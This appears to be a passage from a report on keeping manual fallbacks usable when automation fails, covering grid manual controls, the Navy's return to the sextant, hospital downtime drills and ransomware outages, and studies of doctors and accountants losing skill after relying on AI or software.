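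### The American program to study older controls

Senator Angus King of Maine and three colleagues introduced a bill on this in June 2016. At a 2017 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Cybersecurity Threats to the U.S. Electric Grid* (2018), King asked whether there were "back to the future answers at critical points". He warned that time was running out. The bill became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill.

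The law set up a two-year pilot program in the national laboratories with energy companies that volunteered. The program had to identify new kinds of security weakness and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical systems. The enacted text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lists analog controls first among the technologies to evaluate. An earlier version of the bill, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-246*, also required a feasibility analysis of each method. The committee's 2019 version authorized $11.5 million and gave federal agencies no new power to regulate, so even a finding in favour of manual backups would not have obliged utilities to install them.

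The Department of Energy formed a task force with members from 35 organisations. The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) lists its main results:

- 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems
- a reference design for the digital systems that run electrical equipment, with versions for four settings such as substations
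- a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards
- a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which means designing physical systems so that a cyberattack can do less harm.

None of these is a manual or analog backup. The engineering strategy comes closest, because an engineer following it could choose a hand-operated control as one way to limit the damage. The other results help utilities describe and secure their digital systems, which is useful but isn't what King had asked about. The laboratories may have studied older controls without publishing the results, since the Senate bill exempted from public-records laws the information that companies shared. Some of the work may also have remained in draft as the task force wound up, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* page. A utility can't learn from the published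 results which of its breakers need a hand control or what one would cost.

### What GridEx tests

After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised developing and practising contingency plans for safely running or shutting down equipment when the control system is working against its operators. The largest exercise of this kind in North America is GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre has run every two years since 2011. The third was in November 2015, five weeks before the attack.

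GridEx is a two-day exercise in which utilities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks. Players receive messages describing what has failed, then work out whom to call, which systems to disconnect and how to restore supply. Executives and government officials separately discuss the decisions they would have to make. The exercise is good at exposing gaps in coordination, such as two companies counting on the same spare transformer, or control room staff not knowing whom to tell about an intrusion.

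But no real breaker opens during GridEx. A utility can add its own fieldwork, but it can also take part without sending a crew to a substation. If the plan calls for 40 people to switch equipment by hand, players can assume that those 40 people exist, can get there and remember how to do it. The exercise also lasts only two days, whereas the Ukrainian companies worked without their automated controls for months. And because participation is voluntary, the least prepared utilities can stay away.

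Manual recovery can also be tested on real equipment. Starting in 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran exercises on Plum Island, off Long Island, in which utility crews tried to restart a small, isolated grid while a team of mock attackers interfered. Crews could make mistakes that a discussion would never reveal. Few utilities can send people to an island for a week, but a utility could pick one substation, turn off its remote controls on a quiet day and time a crew as it takes over. Hospitals do something similar when they practise working on paper.

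### How the Navy gave up the sextant

A sextant measures the angle between a star and the horizon. At any moment, each star is directly above one point on the Earth, which an almanac lists. If the star is 60 degrees above the horizon, the ship is 30 degrees away from that point. Each degree is 60 nautical miles, so the ship is somewhere on a circle centered on that point with a radius of 1,800 nautical miles. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross. Navigators usually know roughly where they are, which rules out one of the two, and a third star provides a check.

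The method needs an accurate clock because the Earth turns. A clock that is four seconds wrong can put the calculated position off by a nautical mile. Navigators also need to see the stars and the horizon at the same time, which usually means dawn or dusk, under a clear sky.

When the US Naval Academy in Annapolis dropped its full course in celestial navigation in 1998, officials pointed out that a sextant was accurate to about three miles and a computer linked to GPS satellites to about 60 feet. The Navy ended celestial training across the fleet in 2006. It restored the training in 2011 for officers serving as ships' navigators, and the academy resumed lessons in 2015. The Navy also planned to extend the training to enlisted sailors.

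The Navy brought back the sextant because it had come to depend on GPS, which an enemy could interfere with. GPS signals are weak by the time they reach a ship, so a transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. A cyberattack could also disable the computers that use them. Interference with GPS has since become a regular hazard for ships in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Persian Gulf.

### Who could still teach it

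The Navy was lucky that much of the knowledge had survived elsewhere. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. An international convention requires deck officers on merchant ships to be able to fix a position from the stars, though it exempts warships. Older naval officers had also learned the method before the cuts. Someone who graduated from Annapolis in 1997 could still have been serving in 2015, but would probably have retired by 2030. The US Naval Observatory had also kept helping to produce the almanac every year.

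If merchant shipping had also stopped teaching celestial navigation, the Navy would have had to depend on retired officers and books. The convention was meant to keep merchant ships safe, but it also happened to preserve the Navy's reserve of teachers.

The lessons that returned to Annapolis were much shorter than the old course, taking up a few hours of a broader navigation class. That is enough time to explain the principle and work through some examples, but it is unlikely to make anyone quick or accurate, especially if years pass before they next pick up a sextant. The class of 2017 was the first to graduate with the new lessons.

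A few hours of instruction may still be reasonable for most officers. A ship needs only a few people who can fix its position, and the restored navigator training is for them. Many warships also carry inertial navigation, which tracks a ship's movements from its last known position without an outside signal, and crews near a coast can use radar and landmarks. The sextant matters most on a long ocean passage, when GPS has been unavailable for days and the error in the inertial system has grown. For the midshipmen, the lessons may be most useful in making later training faster.

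It is hard to tell whether either group can do the job. The Navy does not appear to have published any measure of how accurately its officers navigate by the stars, how long a fix takes them, or how quickly they lose the skill. This would be unusually easy to measure, because GPS gives the ship's true position while it is working. A navigator could take a star fix once a week and record how far off it was. After a year, the Navy would know which ships could cross an ocean without GPS.

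### The parts of a reserve

The two cases differ most in how recently people had used the old method.

| Part of the reserve | Ukrainian distributors in 2015 | US Navy when it restored training |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Manual controls still in the substations | Sextants and almanacs still easy to obtain |
| People | Crews who switched by hand after ordinary faults | Few younger officers who had learned the method |
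| Teachers | Experienced colleagues | Older officers and merchant marine schools |
| Procedures | Those already in use for storms and breakdowns | Written methods intact, but courses to rebuild |
| Time to bring into use | Three to six hours | Several years to restore training |

The times in the last row are not strictly comparable, because the Ukrainian companies were in an emergency, while the Navy was reorganising its courses in peacetime and could have moved faster if necessary. But even in an emergency, the Navy would first have had to teach people to navigate by sextant, whereas the Ukrainian crews could simply drive to the substations.

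Equipment is often the easiest part to keep, if nobody removes it. A sextant can sit in a box for ten years and still work after a quick adjustment. A hand-operated breaker needs more care because its parts can seize. People lose skill with disuse, as the long-haul pilots' tests showed, and they also retire or change jobs. The loss of teachers is harder to notice, because the organisation can keep working for years with the people they trained. Procedures go out of date whenever someone changes the system they describe. A switching plan from 2010 may be dangerous if the company has since rerouted a line.

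All of these parts also have to work without the system they are meant to replace. The Navy has software that does the arithmetic for a star fix quickly and with fewer mistakes, but a navigator who can only use the software has a fallback for losing GPS and none for losing the ship's computers. A utility that keeps its manual switching instructions on a network it may have to shut down should also have them on paper. Any plan to keep people in practice in case an AI system fails also has to work without that system.

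### What upkeep costs and why it gets cut

Keeping a reserve usable can be cheap. If two workers spend half a day a year at each of 50 substations, checking the manual controls and practising with them, the total is 400 hours, or about a fifth of one full-time job. Having enough people to run those substations by hand for months costs much more, and few companies would keep 210 extra workers for an event that may never happen. They can instead train staff from other departments or arrange to borrow crews from neighbouring companies, as E-ISAC and SANS suggest. Borrowing works less well if the neighbours are also under attack, as happened when three Ukrainian companies lost power on the same afternoon.

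The Navy mainly gives up teaching time to keep the sextant in reserve. Each additional hour of lessons for a class of about 1,000 midshipmen takes about 1,000 student-hours from subjects they are more likely to use. The Naval Academy's 1998 decision was reasonable as a comparison between two working methods, but comparing their accuracy left out the sextant's value as a backup if GPS stopped working.

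Reserves are easy to cut to save money because performance doesn't suffer right away. A utility that removes its manual controls immediately saves on maintenance and still delivers power. If an attack comes eight years later, the manager who removed them may have left, and nobody will have a record of how quickly the old crews could have restored power. Each quiet year also makes the reserve look less necessary, much as low accident rates make pilot training look less necessary.

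Better equipment makes this worse, as Bainbridge warned. The Ukrainian companies got much of their training for free by dealing with storms and faults, but a utility with a more reliable grid has to pay for that practice.

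## Hospitals on paper: drills for working without computers

Like the Ukrainian crews, hospital staff get some practice from ordinary breakdowns, but only briefly. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites a busy urban emergency department whose electronic records failed 12 times between May 2016 and December 2017, for a total of 58 hours. The average failure, about five hours, is long enough to make staff look for the paper forms but too short to show what happens when the forms run out.

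### How a hospital works without its records

Doctors use an electronic record to order drugs, tests and scans. Laboratories return results through it, nurses consult it before giving a dose, and its software warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. When the record fails, staff lose the patient's history and the automatic checks, and they have to find another way to send orders.

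Hospitals call a period without working computers downtime. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US government's health technology office, covers most of the procedure. When a hospital's system stops responding, someone first has to declare downtime. A written policy should specify when to do this, who then takes charge on the clinical and technical sides, and how they will reach everyone. Email and internet phones may run on the network that has failed, so ONC suggests a call tree on mobile phones. A hospital with a backup system at another site should ideally switch to it within two hours.

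Nurses meanwhile open a read-only copy of the record, which the hospital should update at least hourly. The copy may show that a patient is allergic to penicillin and had a blood thinner at noon. Nobody can add to it, so new orders go on paper. A doctor fills in a form for a blood test, a nurse labels the sample by hand, and a runner takes both to the laboratory. Another runner brings back the result, or a technician phones it to the ward if it is urgent. A patient who arrives at 3 p.m. isn't in the copy, so the registration desk issues a temporary number.

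When the system returns, staff have to match each temporary number to the right patient and enter what they wrote on paper. ONC recommends entering orders as coded data, not just scanning the forms, because software generally can't check a new prescription against a drug that appears only in a scanned form. Radiology departments have similar work to do. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a 2020 attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network, during which radiologists wrote their reports on paper and stored images on discs. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the archive manually and dictate the reports again.

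### What US rules require

Federal law requires hospitals to have emergency plans but is less strict about practising them. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires plans for backing up data, restoring it and operating in an emergency, but hospitals can replace testing of these plans with an alternative if they document why testing would not be reasonable. Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people, separately requires hospitals to hold two emergency exercises a year. At least one must normally be live, but a hospital can choose a flood or a mass shooting as the scenario and never practise working without its computers.

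ONC's guide is more specific. It marks training and testing staff on downtime procedures as required, and recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year and enough paper forms on each ward for at least eight hours. But the guide has no legal force of its own, and hospitals use it to score themselves. Sweden seems to have a similar gap. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, which describes an outage of several days in a county of 457,000 people, notes that legislation is strict about who may see a record but generally less detailed about routines for when the system fails.

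In 2016 the US health department's inspector general reported that almost all the hospitals it surveyed had a written plan for working without computers. More than half had experienced an unplanned disruption, which delayed care at about a quarter of those hospitals. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014) surveyed 50 mostly large US health care institutions and found that 70 percent had had at least one unplanned outage of more than eight hours in the previous three years, longer than an eight-hour supply of paper forms would last.

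It is harder to tell how often hospitals practise, because there seems to be no national count of downtime drills. There also seems to be no national data on how long an outage the drills assume, but the eight hours of forms is a rough clue that planners mostly have a single shift in mind.

### Two hours and four weeks

Hospitals can manage a short outage well if they choose the time. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how a hospital with 1,936 inpatients shut down its system for an upgrade from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m. Staff had advance notice and a separate emergency prescription system. They issued only 22 prescriptions during the shutdown, which took less than 19 minutes each to carry out on average.

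A cyberattack can come when a hospital is busy, and the damage can last for weeks. Ascension, which ran about 140 US hospitals, took about five weeks to restore its electronic records after an attack in May 2024. Kettering Health in Ohio took about two weeks after an attack in 2025.

The longer an outage lasts, the more entries staff have to catch up on afterwards. In a hypothetical hospital with 300 inpatients, staff make 40 entries a day in each patient's record, or 500 an hour in total. After a two-hour outage, they have 1,000 entries to catch up on. At a minute each, that is about 17 hours of work, which a few people can finish the next day. After a four-week outage, they have 336,000 entries, enough to keep 35 people busy full time for another four weeks.

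| Part of the fallback | Two-hour outage | Four-week outage |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only copy | At most a few hours old | Out of date, and missing every new patient |
| Paper forms | Stock on the ward is enough | Staff must print more and design new ones |
| People who need the skill | One shift | Every shift, including temporary staff |
| Treatment that can wait | Staff postpone it until the evening | Staff must find another hospital or accept the harm of delay |
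| Entries to make afterwards | 1,000 | 336,000 |

A hospital that has practised only for the first column may find that its plan stops being useful on the second day.

### Errors during downtime

Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 patient-safety reports and found 76 about incidents during downtime (*Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime*, 2018). About half of the 76 concerned laboratory orders and results. In 35, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or did not have one. In 21, staff had carried out the procedure successfully but something still went wrong.

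These figures can't show how often procedures fail, because staff file reports only when something goes wrong. Many incidents also go unrecorded. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies and point out that staff usually report incidents through the computers that an attack disables.

After an unplanned outage, a critical care unit at King's College Hospital in London checked its charts instead of relying on reports. It found 26 medication errors and one unrecorded allergy among 47 patients, according to *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). Pharmacists had double-checked only some of the paper charts. Without a count from an ordinary day, it is impossible to tell how many of the errors were due to the outage. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO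 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* explains that paper makes errors more likely and harder to catch because people copy information by hand while the electronic checks are off.

A single fault can also hit many hospitals at once. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to see which hospital services had stopped responding. Of 2,232 US hospitals, 759 (34 percent) had disruptions. The researchers counted 1,098 affected services, 239 of which directly concerned patient care. Most services came back within six hours. The scans could not confirm that CrowdStrike's software caused each failure or show whether any patient came to harm. Still, the results suggest that a hospital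 planning to send its patients to a neighbour could find that the neighbour has lost its computers too.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The best evidence on deaths concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines its effects on Medicare patients. The earlier working paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) covers 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

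The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who went home earlier, so they would have a higher death rate even without an attack. To allow for this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, as Quandt and Jones did for sunset laws, and subtracted the gap in death rates over the same dates at other hospitals in the state.

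In the working paper, the share of these patients who died in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points. Among patients whose stays ended in the five weeks before the attack, about 3.7 percent died in hospital. The increase was 1.2 points when the researchers instead compared attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later. It was between 1.3 and 1.9 points in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care, and more than 2 points among Black patients. Straw and colleagues report the published estimates as a 34 to 38 percent rise in deaths in hospital, and 69 to 76 Medicare deaths over the six years, or about one a month.

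The size of the effect is uncertain. The 0.77-point increase was only marginally significant, and the researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital might have died within weeks anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a longer effect. Still, the increase was larger in the most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if losing the computers caused it.

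Patient numbers at attacked hospitals also fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients without a measurable rise in deaths. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one attack, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent.

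### Ireland, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 130,000 staff. The official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee opened in March 2021. Eight weeks later, at 1 a.m. on May 14, the attackers set off their ransomware. Hospitals reported locked systems before 3 a.m., and the HSE switched off all its computer systems that day to contain the attack.

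The HSE therefore had the authority to stop everything within hours and did so, but it had little to fall back on. Staff lost patient histories, laboratory systems, email and networked phones all at once. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

For *A resilient workforce*, Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 staff four to five months later. Staff had designed paper forms, opened Gmail accounts, sent letters by post and met in person every day. Radiologists had gone back to printing film. But many staff had never kept records on paper, and more experienced colleagues had to train them during the emergency. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* summarises the experience of a trauma center that had the same problem.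 Junior doctors who were competent with digital systems struggled with manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them. Like the Navy with its sextants, hospitals can fall back on paper only while they still have people who learned to work that way.

Some work, such as radiotherapy, could not move to paper. Radiotherapy relies on large sets of images and computer-planned doses, and paperless departments had become common, according to *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy*. One department could not treat its patients or even identify them to tell them not to come. Clinicians reconstructed some very high doses from memory, and private hospitals took patients whose treatment could not wait. One participant still woke at four in the morning worrying about those decisions.

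Some services had backup copies with basic patient data for the previous 7 to 15 days, but these were meant for short outages and were soon useless. Services that still used paper were hardly affected by the attack, and some care home staff found they had more time to sit and talk with residents. PwC found that paper-based services were arguably the best equipped to carry on, but took this as a sign of how much the health service still had to modernise. That is a fair reading, since a service that stays on paper to survive a rare attack goes without electronic checks the rest of the time.

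Recovery took 130 days. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) compares this with an average of 70 days. Recovery would probably have taken much longer if the attackers had not posted a working decryption key on May 20. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half its applications by June 14. By September 21 it had restored 1,075 of 1,087.

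Poor preparation caused some of the delay. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and it had designed its backups mainly to recover one system at a time. Managers could have discovered both problems by talking through a recovery in a meeting.

The focus groups were small and made up of volunteers, so their experience may not be typical. Moore and colleagues found no evidence that care in the immediate aftermath had harmed patients, but clinicians suspected that they would not know the full effects for a long time.

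### Discussion exercises and live drills

In a discussion exercise, managers imagine that the record system has failed and talk through who declares downtime, when to divert ambulances and which systems to restore first. This takes a morning and puts no patient at risk. It works well for decisions that managers would make in an office, such as drawing up the priority list that the HSE lacked. But as with GridEx, players can assume that front-line staff will know what to do.

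In a live drill, a ward stops using the system. Nurses have to find the forms, log in to the read-only copy and get a blood result back on paper. They may discover that the password no longer works or that half the night shift has never seen the order form. CRICO, which insures Harvard's teaching hospitals, wants every clinician to take part in a drill and recommends holding drills at various times and places. A single drill on a weekday morning would miss the night staff, who have fewer colleagues to ask for help.

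Neither kind of exercise reveals much about a long outage if it always begins with the first hour. Managers could instead start a discussion exercise on day ten, with an outdated read-only copy, exhausted staff and thousands of forms still to be entered. They could then test parts of that scenario for real. A nurse who has just come on shift could try to work out a patient's treatment from nine days of paper notes. Technicians could time how long it takes to restore several systems from backups at once.

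### Whether drilled hospitals do better

No published study appears to compare hospitals that had drilled for outages with hospitals that had not. McGlave and colleagues had data on each hospital's size, location and services, but not on drills. No hospital system appears to have published a comparison of long outages before and after it revised its plan. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that Hannah Neprash began a project in July 2026 on attacks against rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients, and that the project should help identify ways to protect care.

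The existing advice rests mostly on experience. *When all computers shut down*, an account of an attack on an Israeli hospital, recommends simulated shutdowns. It also found that restoring the electronic records and the imaging archive was the most important step in returning to normal work. Hospitals therefore still need a reliable backup, even though drills can make the weeks of working on paper safer.

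The Irish and American accounts indirectly support practicing on paper, because people who had worked that way before coped better and could teach others. But most of them had learned over years of daily work, and a two-hour annual drill may give a nurse much less skill. The drill is probably more useful for helping people find the equipment and remember the steps.

Researchers would also need to measure outcomes over a short enough period. A study of one trauma center, cited by Straw and colleagues, found no difference in mortality or length of stay between years with and without a ransomware attack. Yearly averages can hide a short crisis. If deaths rose by a third for one month, the yearly rate would rise by less than 3 percent.

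Ordinary outages offer a better test. A hospital that can't drill all its wards at once could drill them in random order. When the system next failed, the hospital could compare how long urgent results took, and how many doses were late or wrong, in wards that had practised and wards that had not. An emergency department with 12 outages in 20 months would soon be able to make this comparison.

### The risk to patients

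A live drill takes useful tools away from staff while they are caring for patients. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to downtime spent 10 percent longer in the operating room and 4 percent longer in hospital after surgery than other patients. The London charts suggest that some patients could also get the wrong drug or dose. A hospital that drilled every ward for a full day each month might well harm more patients than it saved, especially if it is unlikely to have a long outage.

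Hospitals can avoid much of this risk. Operating rooms and intensive care units can practise with invented patients, though this is less realistic and takes some staff time. Hospitals can also ask staff to use the paper procedure when systems have to be shut down for upgrades. But if upgrades always happen at 2 a.m., only the night shift learns the procedure, and it practises on very few orders.

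Ordinary wards could hold short daytime drills, one ward at a time, on fully staffed days. An extra nurse could keep the live record open, check each paper order against it, and end the drill if a patient deteriorates. The drill would slow the ward for an afternoon, but staff would make their first mistakes with the forms when the extra nurse could catch them.

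## What happened when AI or automation was withdrawn

In a hospital drill, staff work without computers for an afternoon, knowing they will get them back. Longer withdrawals would reveal more about whether people can take a task back, but organisations seldom publish what happened afterwards. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it could not reliably stop the tool from penalising women's applications, but Frimpong knows of no verified account of how the tool affected the company's later hiring.

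Better evidence comes from doctors who examined patients without their usual AI, and from an accounting firm that gave up a specialised program. Two companies that reversed customer service job cuts show that taking work back is much easier when suitable workers are still available.

### Colonoscopies without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists are usually assessed by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Finding five adenomas in a patient counts the same as finding one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. The rate doesn't measure how many adenomas a doctor missed, because nobody knows how many were there.

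During a colonoscopy, detection software analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. A trial at the centres turned the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors had it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

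Before the introduction of AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger than 6 points.

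Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

Patients may have been harmed less than the headline figure suggests. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced as before, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to show whether doctors missed anything dangerous.

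### Other reasons detection might have fallen

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the AI. The trial's dates allow a fair comparison between days with and without the software, but every examination in the "after" group came after doctors had started using it. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed that winter, the researchers would have needed similar centres that did not introduce it.

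The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier and more tired. However, Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record.

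The results from the days with AI are harder to explain. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on those days, more than the 22.4 percent on days without AI but less than the 28.4 percent before they had any AI. Randomised trials suggest that the software raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so the rate with AI should have been around 36 percent if the doctors and patients had stayed the same.

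Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had got worse, and that the AI made up only part of the loss. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups also used AI on other days and may have lost skill too. But a change in the patients or the working conditions would also lower both rates, so the low rate with AI fits those explanations as well as it fits deskilling.

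Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter responding to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe one possible habit. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, and infer that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching the whole picture. A doctor who does this may search less carefully without AI but still know how to search properly. A lapse of attention is a much smaller obstacle to taking the task back than a lost skill, because a reminder might correct the lapse.

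In another reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may simply shift their attention to other tasks, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. In response to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

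### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real withdrawal than the Polish study, in which the doctors never lost their AI for good. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway uses this measure in place of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require laboratory results.

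| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well without the AI as they had at the start. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

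This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. Those doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, and their progress could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

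Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, fading once the AI is permanently withdrawn. Mori worked on both studies, so the two teams are not simply rivals. If they are right, doctors could take this task back fairly easily, though patients might still get worse examinations in the first weeks.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre for three years while half the examination rooms had AI. It analysed 4,712 patients and found no decline in adenoma detection in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

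The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the patients they examined without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a good adenoma detection rate could hide a decline in finding dangerous growths, and hospitals that want to know whether their doctors can manage without AI should track those findings too.

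The Polish result is a warning worth testing, but the later studies make a large, lasting loss look less likely. None of these studies covers doctors who had used AI daily for ten years. The accounting case covers a longer period of dependence, and the loss was much clearer.

### An accounting firm gives up its software

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life, a process called depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return, and somebody has to track the difference. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost each year in its accounts but only €6,000 in its tax return, the two records are €20,000 apart after five years. With hundreds of assets and several tax forms, an error from the first year is very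 hard to find in the fifth.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm of nearly 1,000 people that does accounting for other companies, which they call AccComp to protect its identity. In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program that calculated depreciation and filled in a copy of the tax form. The program followed rules written by its makers, who updated it whenever the law changed. Accountants typed in the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the program did nearly everything else.

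In 2015 managers decided to put all of AccComp's accounting on one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel and found they no longer knew how. The one colleague whose job was to stay expert in fixed assets disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and produce correct reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

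### How the loss stayed hidden

The program was very good. Before AccComp bought it, the tax agency had regularly sent questions about errors and unclear entries. Afterwards the questions almost stopped, and the accountants reasonably took this as a sign that all was well. When a question did come, the program suggested an answer, and one accountant recalled simply copying it into the reply. The accountants had largely stopped checking the reports, although they were still legally responsible for them.

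AccComp had taken precautions. The program provided explanations of its calculations, its maker offered training, and the in-house expert shared what they learned with the team. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one often stopped listening during training because the program already included the new rules. Managers encouraged outside courses but did not require them, and they never tested anyone's skills. As long as the results were good, they had no obvious reason to spend more on training.

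Even replacing the program did not expose the problem at first. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same case, describes how the accountants tried to list the features they would need in the new system but couldn't name them all, because they did not know everything the old one did. The function that recorded the differences seems to have been left out as a "luxury feature".

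This kind of deskilling is particularly hard to detect. An employee who has forgotten how to do a task can say so and ask for help, but the AccComp accountants were no longer aware of part of the task, so they could not warn their managers. Asking them whether they were ready would not have revealed the gap. Having one of them prepare a client's report by hand and comparing it with the program's version probably would have.

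### Relearning the work

The accountants recovered in several ways at once. They could still open old client records in the discontinued program, so they copied its forms into Excel and worked backwards from the finished figures to the rules. They also read the tax law and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret difficult points. AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses run by the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals so the firm would not depend on one expert again.

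By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. By then AccComp had paid for consultants and training, and at least one accountant had gone from handling fixed assets occasionally to spending most of her time on them. Neither paper gives the total cost of the recovery.

AccComp's accountants also had the old program's records to work from, and the program's maker was still in business and willing to help. Another organisation might lack these advantages. Even with full records, a firm that leaves an AI supplier could have little to work from, because a large model's outputs may not reduce to rules that anyone can copy into a spreadsheet.

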